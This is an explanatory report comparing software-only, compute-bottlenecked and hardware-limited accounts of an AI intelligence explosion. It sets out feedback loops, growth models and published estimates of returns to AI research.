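# Types of intelligence explosion: software-only, compute-bottlenecked and hardware-limited accounts compared

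## What is an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. Better systems do more and better research, which produces still better systems. If this feedback is strong enough, advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it remained a thought experiment for decades because people did nearly all the work of building AI. That has changed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026.

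Researchers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen and what would drive or limit it. Better software alone might be enough to sustain one, a shortage of computing power might soon stop the acceleration, or the pace might be limited by how fast companies can improve and manufacture chips.

### Good's argument and its gap

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly like this:

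1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought the last step followed "unquestionably", and called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his guess that the machine would probably use "vast artificial neural circuitry" describes today's systems rather well.

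The weak point in the argument is the move from step 3 to step 4. A machine that can design a better machine may do so by a smaller margin than its own designers did, and no faster. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reconstructed the argument premise by premise and found that it rests on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If instead a 10 percent gain in one generation yields a 5 percent gain in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on, every machine still designs a better one, as Good supposed, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent.

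Each generation of machines can improve on the last without the improvement being fast. If each generation is 10 percent better but takes a year to build, the machines improve by 10 percent a year, which is ordinary progress. Chalmers adds a further premise to argue that large improvements will come soon, which is that the machines will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but is inclined to think the proportionality thesis plausible anyway. The gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small on the scale of possible minds, but the gap between what they design is enormous. This is suggestive, but it compares two designers facing the same problem, so it doesn't show how much harder the next problem is once somebody has solved the easy ones. Cunningham,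 Althoff and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort, and that similar diminishing returns in AI could stop the explosion that Good took for granted. Whether gains in design ability outpace the rising difficulty depends on measurable quantities, above all on how much extra progress extra research produces.

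An intelligence explosion might also involve only some abilities. Chalmers points out that an ability such as programming might repeatedly improve itself without improving the ability to solve scientific or social problems. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish "narrow" capabilities, useful for improving algorithms, from "broad" ones, useful across the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones doing so.

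### What goes into an AI system

Developers build modern AI systems from algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms are the procedures by which a model (the trained program) learns and produces answers. Data are the text, images, worked problems and practice tasks it learns from. Computing power, or compute, is the arithmetic that chips perform to train and run the model. Chan and colleagues count data as software, along with algorithms, code and the way a company organises its research. A better set of practice problems is therefore a software advance, even if nobody changes the model's code. Hardware covers the quality and quantity of the chips.

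Companies use compute in three ways that matter for the argument:

- **Training compute** goes into producing the final model. An everyday example is the long run, on a great many chips, that produces the next version of a chatbot. Such runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.
- **Experimental compute** goes into testing research ideas. Before the big run, a researcher might train two small models, one on web pages with the duplicates removed and one on the full set, to see which learns better.
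- **Inference compute** goes into running a finished model. When someone photographs a menu and asks a phone to translate it, the reply uses inference compute.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that final training runs used 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that experiments used the other 90 percent.

Inference compute matters especially here because an AI researcher is itself a running model. A company can double the number of AI researchers it runs by doubling its inference chips or, without buying anything, by halving the computation each researcher needs. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands.

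*Effective compute* is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so it treats chips and efficiency as interchangeable. Suppose a company with 1,000 chips buys 2,000 more, tripling its computing power. Its researchers also find training methods that reach the same result with a quarter of the computation, which makes the software four times as efficient. Effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 4 = 12. The company can now train, in the same time, a model that would have required 12,000 chips under the old methods. Effective compute would have grown fourfold even if the company had bought no chips.

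Cunningham and colleagues define software efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. For example, the compute needed to match the text-prediction accuracy of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. The multiplication assumes that a software improvement helps equally at every scale of training, which they treat as a simplification.

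### Patterns of growth

People often use "explosive" for any fast growth, so the word covers four different patterns. The table below illustrates them with a measure of AI capability that starts at 100.

| Pattern | Pace | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth | 10% every month | 100, 110, 121, 133, 146 |
| One-off speed-up | 10% in the first month, 20% in every month after | 100, 110, 132, 158, 190 |
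| Growth that keeps accelerating | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% a month, and so on | 100, 110, 132, 172, 240 |
| Growth to infinity at a finite date | Doublings that take 2 years, 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year, and so on | 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600, and past every finite level by the end of year 4 |

Two months of data cannot distinguish the one-off speed-up from continuing acceleration, because both series are 100, 110, 132. Similarly, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that gains over a few generations of real systems do not establish that acceleration will last, so it treats compounding across many generations as an open research question. Over a year, steady growth of 10 percent a month multiplies the starting level by about 3, whereas a monthly rate that starts at 10 percent and rises by ten percentage points each month multiplies it by about 310.

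The series in the last row comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of doubling it. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and the fourth a quarter. The times add up to four years, by which point infinitely many doublings would have happened. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and notes that it is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, because machines could get faster without getting cleverer, or the reverse.

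Economists usually describe these patterns with one formula, dA/dt = kAᵖ, where A is the level of capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k and p are constants. Growth is exponential when p = 1, and A reaches infinity at a finite date when p is above 1. For example, if p = 2, k = 1 and A starts at 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which equals 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and is undefined at t = 1.

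The formula cannot represent the third row of the table, growth that accelerates forever but stays finite at every date. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this omission has misled people, and that a strong feedback loop would normally produce this kind of growth. The formula treats feedback as continuous, but each trip round the loop, such as designing and training a successor model, takes some time, called the *generation time*. If that time never falls below one month, at most twelve generations fit into a year, and because each adds a finite amount, the total is finite however large the additions are. Reaching infinity requires infinitely many generations in a finite period, so generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. Times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on shrink fast enough, because they add up to 2, but times of 1, ½, ⅓,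 ¼ and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit.

Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field expects growth to become literally infinite. A model that predicts this can still describe real growth well over a long period, but something outside the model must slow growth before the predicted date.

Whether AI progress is "accelerating" also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess, where players' Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, the ratio that gives the odds of winning. A program that gains the same number of Elo points each year improves linearly on the Elo scale and exponentially on the other, and neither scale is obviously the right one. Effective compute avoids some of this ambiguity because it counts something definite. But a model in which only efficiency rises sharply describes what Ord calls an "efficiency explosion",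 and even unlimited effective compute might leave a system weak at tasks whose results nobody can score clearly.

### Rival definitions

The terminology for intelligence explosions is unsettled. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham collected about thirty definitions published between 1965 and 2026 and found that most of the terms were coined once and never used again. *Recursive self-improvement* is one of the few that caught on, and it causes the most confusion. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to AI that contributes to speeding up AI research. A month later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserved it for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and added that "we are not there yet". Recursive self-improvement has therefore begun under the Axios definition but not under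 Anthropic's.

Other writers use definitions that fall in between or cover every case. According to a note from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, some people use the term only when feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Ord includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly taper off.

Writers use "intelligence explosion" only a little more consistently. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used it solely for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, the last row of the table. They gave separate names to two milestones that people often confuse with it. *R&D automatability* means that AI can make technological improvements on its own at least as well as human researchers, at equal cost. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems alone can keep progress accelerating without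 growth in outside inputs. AI could reach the first milestone without the second if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the AI workforce. In the same month, Chan and colleagues defined an explosion by its speed, as the compression of years of advances into months or less. The philosopher David Thorstad includes the outcome as well, describing the hypothesis as one in which artificial agents quickly become orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than their creators.

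From here on, this report uses *intelligence explosion* as Chan and colleagues do, to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The infinity definition would exclude almost everything that people in the field expect. Defining the term by time also avoids the chess problem, because the date on which a system reaches a given level doesn't depend on the scale used to measure that level. *Self-sustaining acceleration* still has a separate meaning, which is progress that keeps speeding up while human staff, hardware and other outside inputs stay fixed. This report uses "recursive self-improvement" only where a source does.

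In this usage, an explosion can happen without a self-sustaining acceleration, and vice versa. If the pace of progress jumped once to twelve times its previous level, two years of progress would take two months. That would count as an explosion even if the pace never rose again. A self-sustaining acceleration that levelled off at one and a half times the previous pace would not count as one.

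## How do the three accounts differ?

The software-only, compute-bottlenecked and hardware-limited accounts differ over how much of the work of producing AI would have to be automated before progress could explode. That work includes writing better training code, designing chips and building chip factories. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the Oxford research institute Forethought, sorts the work into three feedback loops.

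### Three loops and three explosions

- In the software loop, AI systems improve AI software. Developers use the improvements to build better AI systems, which do the next round of research on the same chips.
- In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design from engineers at companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print their circuits). Existing factories then turn out better chips, which run more and better AI engineers.
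- In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials, build new chip factories and run them. The extra chips support more and better AI, which designs better robots.

The boundaries between the loops are blurry. For example, an improvement to a manufacturing process may let a factory make both better chips and more of them. Davidson and colleagues call their choice of three loops "natural but somewhat arbitrary", and Ord gives six examples of loops, four in software and two in chips.

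Solomonoff's speed explosion is a chip technology loop, but it leaves out manufacturing. Ord points out that there are practical limits to how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of faster chips, especially if the chips require a new method.

Davidson and colleagues think three combinations of the loops are especially plausible, though any combination is possible in principle. A *software explosion* needs only the software loop. An *AI-technology explosion* needs the software and chip technology loops, and a *full-stack explosion* needs all three. Earlier loops keep running after later ones start. Even if the software loop stalls for lack of new ideas, it may pick up again, because new chips allow further improvements in software suited to them.

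On these accounts, an explosion that needs more feedback loops would be less sudden. If the software loop is strong enough by itself, progress takes off before new chips matter much. Otherwise, it takes off only after the slower chip loops have had time to work. The delay comes from the weaker software loop, not from the extra loops, which can only add to progress.

### What research needs and how fast chips can grow

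The software-only account predicts a software explosion. The hardware-limited account predicts an AI-technology or full-stack explosion. The compute-bottlenecked account is a claim about what software research needs, so it doesn't correspond to any of the three explosions. If it is true, the software loop cannot produce an explosion on its own.

For example, suppose a company has 10,000 chips for research, and testing an idea takes 100 of them for a week. The company can run 100 tests a week, of which five lead to an improvement. A million AI researchers could choose and design the tests much better, but even if every test succeeded, the company would make 100 improvements a week, so progress would be at most 20 times faster. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which sets out this objection in order to answer it, explains that ideas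 also get harder to find, so each improvement takes more tests than the last. With a fixed number of chips, progress would therefore slow down.

Better software would ease the bottleneck in this example by reducing the computation each test needs. If new methods halve it, the company can run 200 tests a week. The compute-bottlenecked account must therefore also assume that tests grow along with the models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build this into one version of their economic model by counting only experiments near the scale of the largest training runs. An efficiency gain then leaves the number of experiments unchanged, because it raises the effective size of the training run and of the experimental budget in the same proportion.

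Chan and colleagues treat this premise as the crux. They think the limited data available rule out a software explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but they find it unclear whether experiments need this. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, though these may reveal little about what works at much larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues list inference and training compute as possible bottlenecks alongside experimental compute.

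The hardware-limited account concerns how fast the supply of compute can grow. Someone can hold both this account and the compute-bottlenecked one, believing that software research needs more and more compute and that AI can eventually help supply it. On this combined view, an explosion is possible, but only at the pace of the chip industry. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, forecast how a slowdown in compute would affect the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. Their model ties algorithmic progress to investment in compute, which rules out a software-only singularity.

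The compute-bottlenecked and hardware-limited accounts do not imply each other. Someone who thinks that research needs ever more compute, and that AI can do little to speed up chipmaking, should expect no explosion. Diminishing returns could also stop the software loop even with unlimited experiments, and any explosion would then have to come through hardware.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes two main camps among people who have thought most about the question. The "faster" camp, typically people with backgrounds in mathematics, philosophy, physics or computer science, expects steady progress and then a software-driven explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. The "slower" camp, typically economists, thinks the software loop won't work and expects chips and robots to drive an explosion that builds over 5 to 20 years.

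Even the slower camp expects enormous changes. 80,000 Hours cites GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, as an example. *Announcing GATE* reports a prediction that investment in compute may exceed 10 percent of world GDP, roughly 50 times its level when Epoch AI released the model.

### Why software would come first

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, chip technology second and chip production last. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies know their own workflows and can generate the data needed to automate them. The companies also have a strong incentive to automate it first, because software improvements bring benefits soonest.

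Chip research is harder to automate. Much of the expertise passes from master to apprentice at companies that don't build AI, so AI developers have less data to train on. The tasks are more varied, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production also requires physical work throughout the supply chain, from mining to running the factory, and AI has progressed relatively slowly in robotics.

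Recent figures fit the first step of this order. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. These figures don't measure how far behind chip research is. If the gap is long, the software loop would run alone for years, but if it is short, the chip loops would start before anyone could tell whether software alone was enough.

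The loops also take different amounts of time. The main delay in the software loop is the training run, which takes about three months, though Davidson and colleagues note that improving an already trained model takes much less time.

The chip technology loop takes many months because new chips take time to accumulate, even though factories can start printing a new design within weeks. Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many chips as already exist would take about 12 months, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about once a year. For example, if the world has 100 chips, factories make 100 more each year, and AI doubles the power of the design, total computing power after a year is 100 + 200 = 300 units, which is 50% more than the 200 units under the old design. A company could benefit sooner by devoting a larger share of the new chips to its biggest training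 runs.

The chip production loop is the slowest because a new factory takes years to build.

All three figures are averages over very different kinds of work. Within chip technology, Nvidia can often send a new design straight to the factory, but ASML's research leads to new machines that must be built and installed before they can print chips. Basic materials science can take longer still. Davidson and colleagues expect the quicker parts of each loop to drive most of its progress, so they don't think the slowest part must set the pace. They also expect AI to shorten the delays in the slower parts. That is more speculative, since it assumes that better AI can speed up construction and physical experiments as well as thinking.

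### The odds of acceleration

When AI takes over a loop, progress jumps to a faster pace. After that it may keep speeding up or fade. Davidson and colleagues count progress as accelerating if each advance, such as the one from the language model GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the last. They give these rough odds that it would accelerate after full automation:

| Explosion | Would its last loop be enough alone? | Would all its loops together be enough? |
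|---|---|---|
| Software | About 50% (software) | About 50% |
| AI-technology | About 65% (chip technology) | About 75% |
| Full-stack | About 80% (chip production) | About 90% |

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give the reasoning in a companion note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). For each loop they estimate r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. They put r at around 1 or slightly higher for software, and comfortably above 1 for chip technology. They are most confident that r is above 1 for chip production, because twice as many robots can build twice as many things, including robots, and any improvement in robot technology increases output further.

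Combining loops makes acceleration more likely because their r values add. Suppose that doubling the research input multiplies software efficiency by 1.74 (r = 0.8) and chip performance by 1.41 (r = 0.5). Effective compute is the product of the two, so it rises 2.46-fold (r = 1.3). The two loops together would therefore accelerate, although neither would alone.

The loops could also fail together. If extra compute doesn't produce extra intelligence, both chip loops weaken, and if extra intelligence doesn't help with research, all three weaken. This correlation helps explain why the combined odds aren't higher. If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one would be enough on its own would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 82.5 percent, but Davidson and colleagues give 75 percent for the two together.

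The odds in the table exclude human bottlenecks such as regulation, conflict and cultural constraints, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower. They also assume that AI has already automated the relevant work. This assumption is especially demanding for a full-stack explosion, which has the highest odds, at 90 percent, but requires robots that can build and run chip factories. The 90 percent is therefore not the probability that a full-stack explosion will happen.

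Acceleration could also be brief, since physical limits eventually end it. Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. This is compatible with the 50 percent in the table, because software progress could accelerate for a while without effective compute growing nearly that much.

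### Gradual, bumpy and rapid paths

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which the explosions might follow one another:

- On the gradual path, progress is slow at first and becomes fast only later, as the hardware loops gather strength.
- On the bumpy path, an early burst of software progress brings limited gains. Progress then slows until the hardware loops speed it up again.
- On the rapid path, a software explosion raises effective compute at least a million-fold within months. The resulting technology shortens the delays in chipmaking, so the hardware loops take over before progress noticeably slows.

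Someone who holds both the compute-bottlenecked and hardware-limited accounts might expect the bumpy path. During the first burst, it could be hard to tell from the rapid path, because software would be improving quickly on both. Davidson and colleagues note that there has been little strategic thinking about the gradual and bumpy paths, on which AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion. The path also affects who gains power, since the chip loops depend on suppliers in many countries.

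In another path that 80,000 Hours considers quite likely, AI progress gradually slows after 2028 as companies struggle to add computing power. The software loop starts only in the 2030s, once researchers have overcome the last obstacles to automating AI research. Society would have more time to prepare, but the explosion would begin in a world that already had more robots and perhaps more conflict.

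### Telling the accounts apart

Experiments could help resolve some of the disagreement. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much software innovation they achieve. If researchers with small budgets did nearly as well as those with large ones, that would count against the compute-bottlenecked account. Ho and Whitfill also propose checking whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. At the largest scale, this would require a frontier training run, which few organisations can carry out. Neither experiment could reproduce the conditions of an actual explosion, with millions of AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips, so the strongest evidence would come from observing what happens as automation proceeds.

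| Account | Work automated | Assumed bottleneck | Time lag | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-only | Research and engineering at AI companies | None strong enough to prevent an explosion | About 3 months for a new model, less for improving an existing one | AI does nearly all software research, but with hardware fixed, progress soon falls back to its old pace |
| Compute-bottlenecked | The same work, which is not enough by itself | Compute for experiments | Months for software, then a wait for more chips | Software progress keeps accelerating for a long time on a fixed stock of chips |
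| Hardware-limited (AI-technology) | Software research and chip research | How fast factories can turn out better chips | Many months | Years of progress arrive in months with little change in chips, or automated chip research barely speeds up chip improvement |
| Hardware-limited (full-stack) | Software research, chip research and chip production | How fast robots can build factories and make chips | Years | An explosion happens before chip production expands, or fully automated production grows no faster than before |

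## Can software research sustain its own acceleration?

Suppose AI systems do all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. Progress speeds up if the AI workforce grows faster than improvements get harder to find, and slows down if it doesn't. Nearly every estimate of whether software research could sustain its own acceleration starts from an equation economists use to model this relationship.

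### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI research:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

- **A** is the level of software, measured here by its efficiency.
- **dA/dt** is the rate at which A rises.
- **R** is research effort at a given moment, for example the number of researchers at work.
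- **δ** (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. It has no effect on whether progress accelerates.
- **λ** (lambda) sets how much a bigger workforce helps. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.5, they make it only 41 percent faster, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".
- **β** (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0, a fixed workforce improves software by the same percentage every year. If β = 1, it adds the same absolute amount every year, so efficiency might go from 100 to 110, 120 and 130, and the percentage gain shrinks.

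Ideas get harder to find because researchers can make each discovery only once, and they tend to make the easy ones first. Tadepalli's examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

The equation assumes that difficulty rises smoothly, which isn't obvious. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a theoretical and an empirical reason for this assumption. The theoretical reason is that if the problems in a field range from very easy to thousands of times harder, and each solution improves software by some percentage, then steady progress takes exponentially growing effort. The empirical reason is that many industries show a similar pattern, in which costs fall by a constant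 percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and this has held for decades for transistors and solar panels. But that evidence mostly concerns manufacturing experience, not research, and Eth and Davidson think a mistake in the form of the equation is one of those that could overturn their analysis.

### The threshold at r = 1

When people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. Under full automation the same chips run twice as many AI researchers whenever efficiency doubles, so R = cA, where c is a constant. (If people still do some of the tasks, R grows more slowly than this.) Putting cA in place of R gives

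dA/dt = δ · (cA)^λ · A^(1−β) = δc^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

(1/A) · dA/dt = δc^λ · A^(λ−β)

As A increases, its growth rate rises if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, stays the same if r equals 1, and falls if r is below 1. In the general growth formula dA/dt = kAᵖ, the exponent p is 1 + λ − β, so p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. If they are, A becomes infinite at a finite date under this formula.

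This ratio is the same r that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimated for each loop, the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. The connection is easiest to see when λ = 1. Solving the equation then shows that A^β grows in proportion to cumulative research. Doubling cumulative research doubles A^β, which multiplies A by 2^(1/β), or 2^r.

An explosion therefore requires each doubling of efficiency to take less than twice as much research as the one before, which is possible even if ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair need three months, and progress is slowing. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress is speeding up, even though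 the second doubling was harder than the first. If difficulty keeps rising at these rates, r is 0.63 in the first case and 1.71 in the second.

The assumption that R = cA is safest for improvements that reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers. Chan and colleagues also apply it to improvements that make the researchers more capable, but call this potentially questionable. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one brilliant researcher is worth. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact on the world.

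### A worked example

Software's doubling time is inversely proportional to its growth rate, so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ = 1, then β = 1/r and the factor becomes 2^(1/r − 1). In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take three months.

| r | First five doublings (months) | Time to ten doublings, about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.0, 3.6, 4.2, 5.0, 6.0 | 74 months |
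| 1 | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 3.0, 2.7, 2.4, 2.1, 1.9 | 19 months |
| 2 | 3.0, 2.1, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 10 months |

With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.891 times as long as the last, so the infinite series adds up to 3 ÷ (1 − 0.891), or about 27 months. With r = 2, the factor is 0.707 and the total is about 10 months. In the model, efficiency becomes infinite at those times. With r = 0.8, the doublings continue forever but get further and further apart.

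An intelligence explosion is possible even with r below 1, if automation itself speeds up progress enough. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35 percent longer, yet software still improves about 30-fold within a year. They think this is perhaps similar to the present annual gain from software and hardware combined.

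How quickly progress accelerates depends on λ as well as r. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, uses 0.3 as its middle estimate for the exponent corresponding to λ, after allowing for limited compute. With r still at 1.2, each doubling would then take 97 percent as long as the last, and the calculated time to infinite progress would rise from 27 months to 88.

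### Are ideas getting harder to find?

For the economy as a whole, r appears far below 1. The best-known evidence is a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which compares productivity in the United States with the research effort behind it. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalyzed the data. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by an average of 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent. At those rates, research effort grows about 27-fold over the period and productivity only about 2.5-fold.

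Dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of research effort R gives a quick estimate of r. If A grows at a constant rate, the rise in R^λ must offset the rise in A^β, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Here the estimate is 1.41 ÷ 5.15 = 0.27, and Bloom and colleagues' figure is about 0.32. If AI research had returns that low and λ were 1, each doubling of A would take more than four times as long as the last, and the software loop would fade almost at once.

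But the same figures could also mean that the research Bloom and colleagues counted had little to do with productivity. Erdil and colleagues tested this and could not reject it, because if research effort had no effect, chance would still produce a relationship this strong about 13 percent of the time. Effort and productivity both rose so steadily that 66 years of data are only about as informative as three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes growth in the number of researchers drove American productivity must have other reasons to think so.

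In AI research, λ is surely above zero. Chan and colleagues think progress would probably slow dramatically if the leading companies had only a tenth of their researchers, and it is hard to disagree. The fact that companies keep hiring without progress accelerating sharply suggests that β is above zero too. The figure of 0.3 is much less informative about AI. Software efficiency has doubled in months, whereas American productivity took about half a century to double. This difference implies a higher r for AI unless research effort has also grown faster by a similar factor.

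### Estimates for software

The table lists the main published estimates of r for software. The percentages are the intended confidence levels of the statistical ranges, and "judgement" marks a range the researchers chose themselves.

| Study | Measure of software | Measure of effort | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Efficiency of a chess program | Tests run per day | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
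| Erdil and colleagues | Training efficiency in computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | Mostly numbers of researchers | None given | 0.5–2 (judgement) |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | Number of researchers | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 (judgement) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Training efficiency in computer vision | Number of papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
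| Ho and Whitfill | Training efficiency of language models | Number of papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running language models | Staff at AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

The chess estimate has by far the best data. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform and record how much stronger each version is. Erdil and colleagues converted its Elo ratings into efficiency, counting a gain of about 99 points as a doubling, and paired 255 of these measurements with the number of tests per day. Their statistical model allows for random fluctuations and for sudden jumps, like the one in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

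Stockfish also shows that the quick method can be misleading. Its efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and its testing by 23 percent, so simple division gives r = 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. The careful estimate is below 1, but not by enough to rule out 1. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, which would make it hard to separate cause from effect. And because the estimate measures research effort by counting tests, which are experiments, it provides little evidence about what would happen if the number of researchers grew sharply while the number of experiments they could run did not.

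For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for progress, a doubling of efficiency every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Determining the equation's three unknowns (δ, λ and β) takes at least four measurements of efficiency, so they used a Bayesian method, which starts with a very wide range of plausible values and narrows it to fit the data. The resulting range for r, 0.82 to 2.42, is much narrower than the starting range of about 0.03 to 37, but it depends on the starting assumptions and on the equation being right.

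Erdil and colleagues did the same for three other fields, and got middle estimates of 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. The 3.5 is less impressive than it looks, because they based the rate of progress on a claim in a paper's summary that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and assumed that hardware had doubled every two years.

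Ho and Whitfill applied this Bayesian approach to language models, the kind of system most likely to do AI research. Their range is the only one for AI in the table that lies entirely above 1. This result would be the strongest evidence for a self-sustaining loop if the number of papers were a good measure of the effort behind language models.

Eth and Davidson looked at several fields, including algorithms in general, which at the median improved by 28 percent a year while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by around 7 percent. This suggests an r of about 4, though they advise treating that estimate with particular caution. After weighing all the evidence and allowing for improvements that the efficiency figures miss, they guessed that r is between 1 and 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would be fixed.

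Davidson and Houlden made similar adjustments one at a time, starting from the estimate for computer vision:

1. They began with r = 1.4.
2. They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable researchers.
3. They raised it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompts.
4. They cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing.
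5. They cut it to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that appear at each new scale of hardware.
6. They cut it to 1.2 because they expect returns to get worse by 2030, as software moves closer to its limits.

The final figure is close to the starting one only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. Some of these adjustments are little more than guesses, and any of the larger ones could move the answer across the threshold of 1. Without the doubling in the second step, for example, the same sequence ends at about 0.6. The range of 0.4 to 3.6 runs from a third of the middle estimate to three times it. Davidson and Houlden treat all values in that range as equally likely on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58 percent of the probability above 1 and gives their estimate of a roughly 60 percent chance of acceleration.

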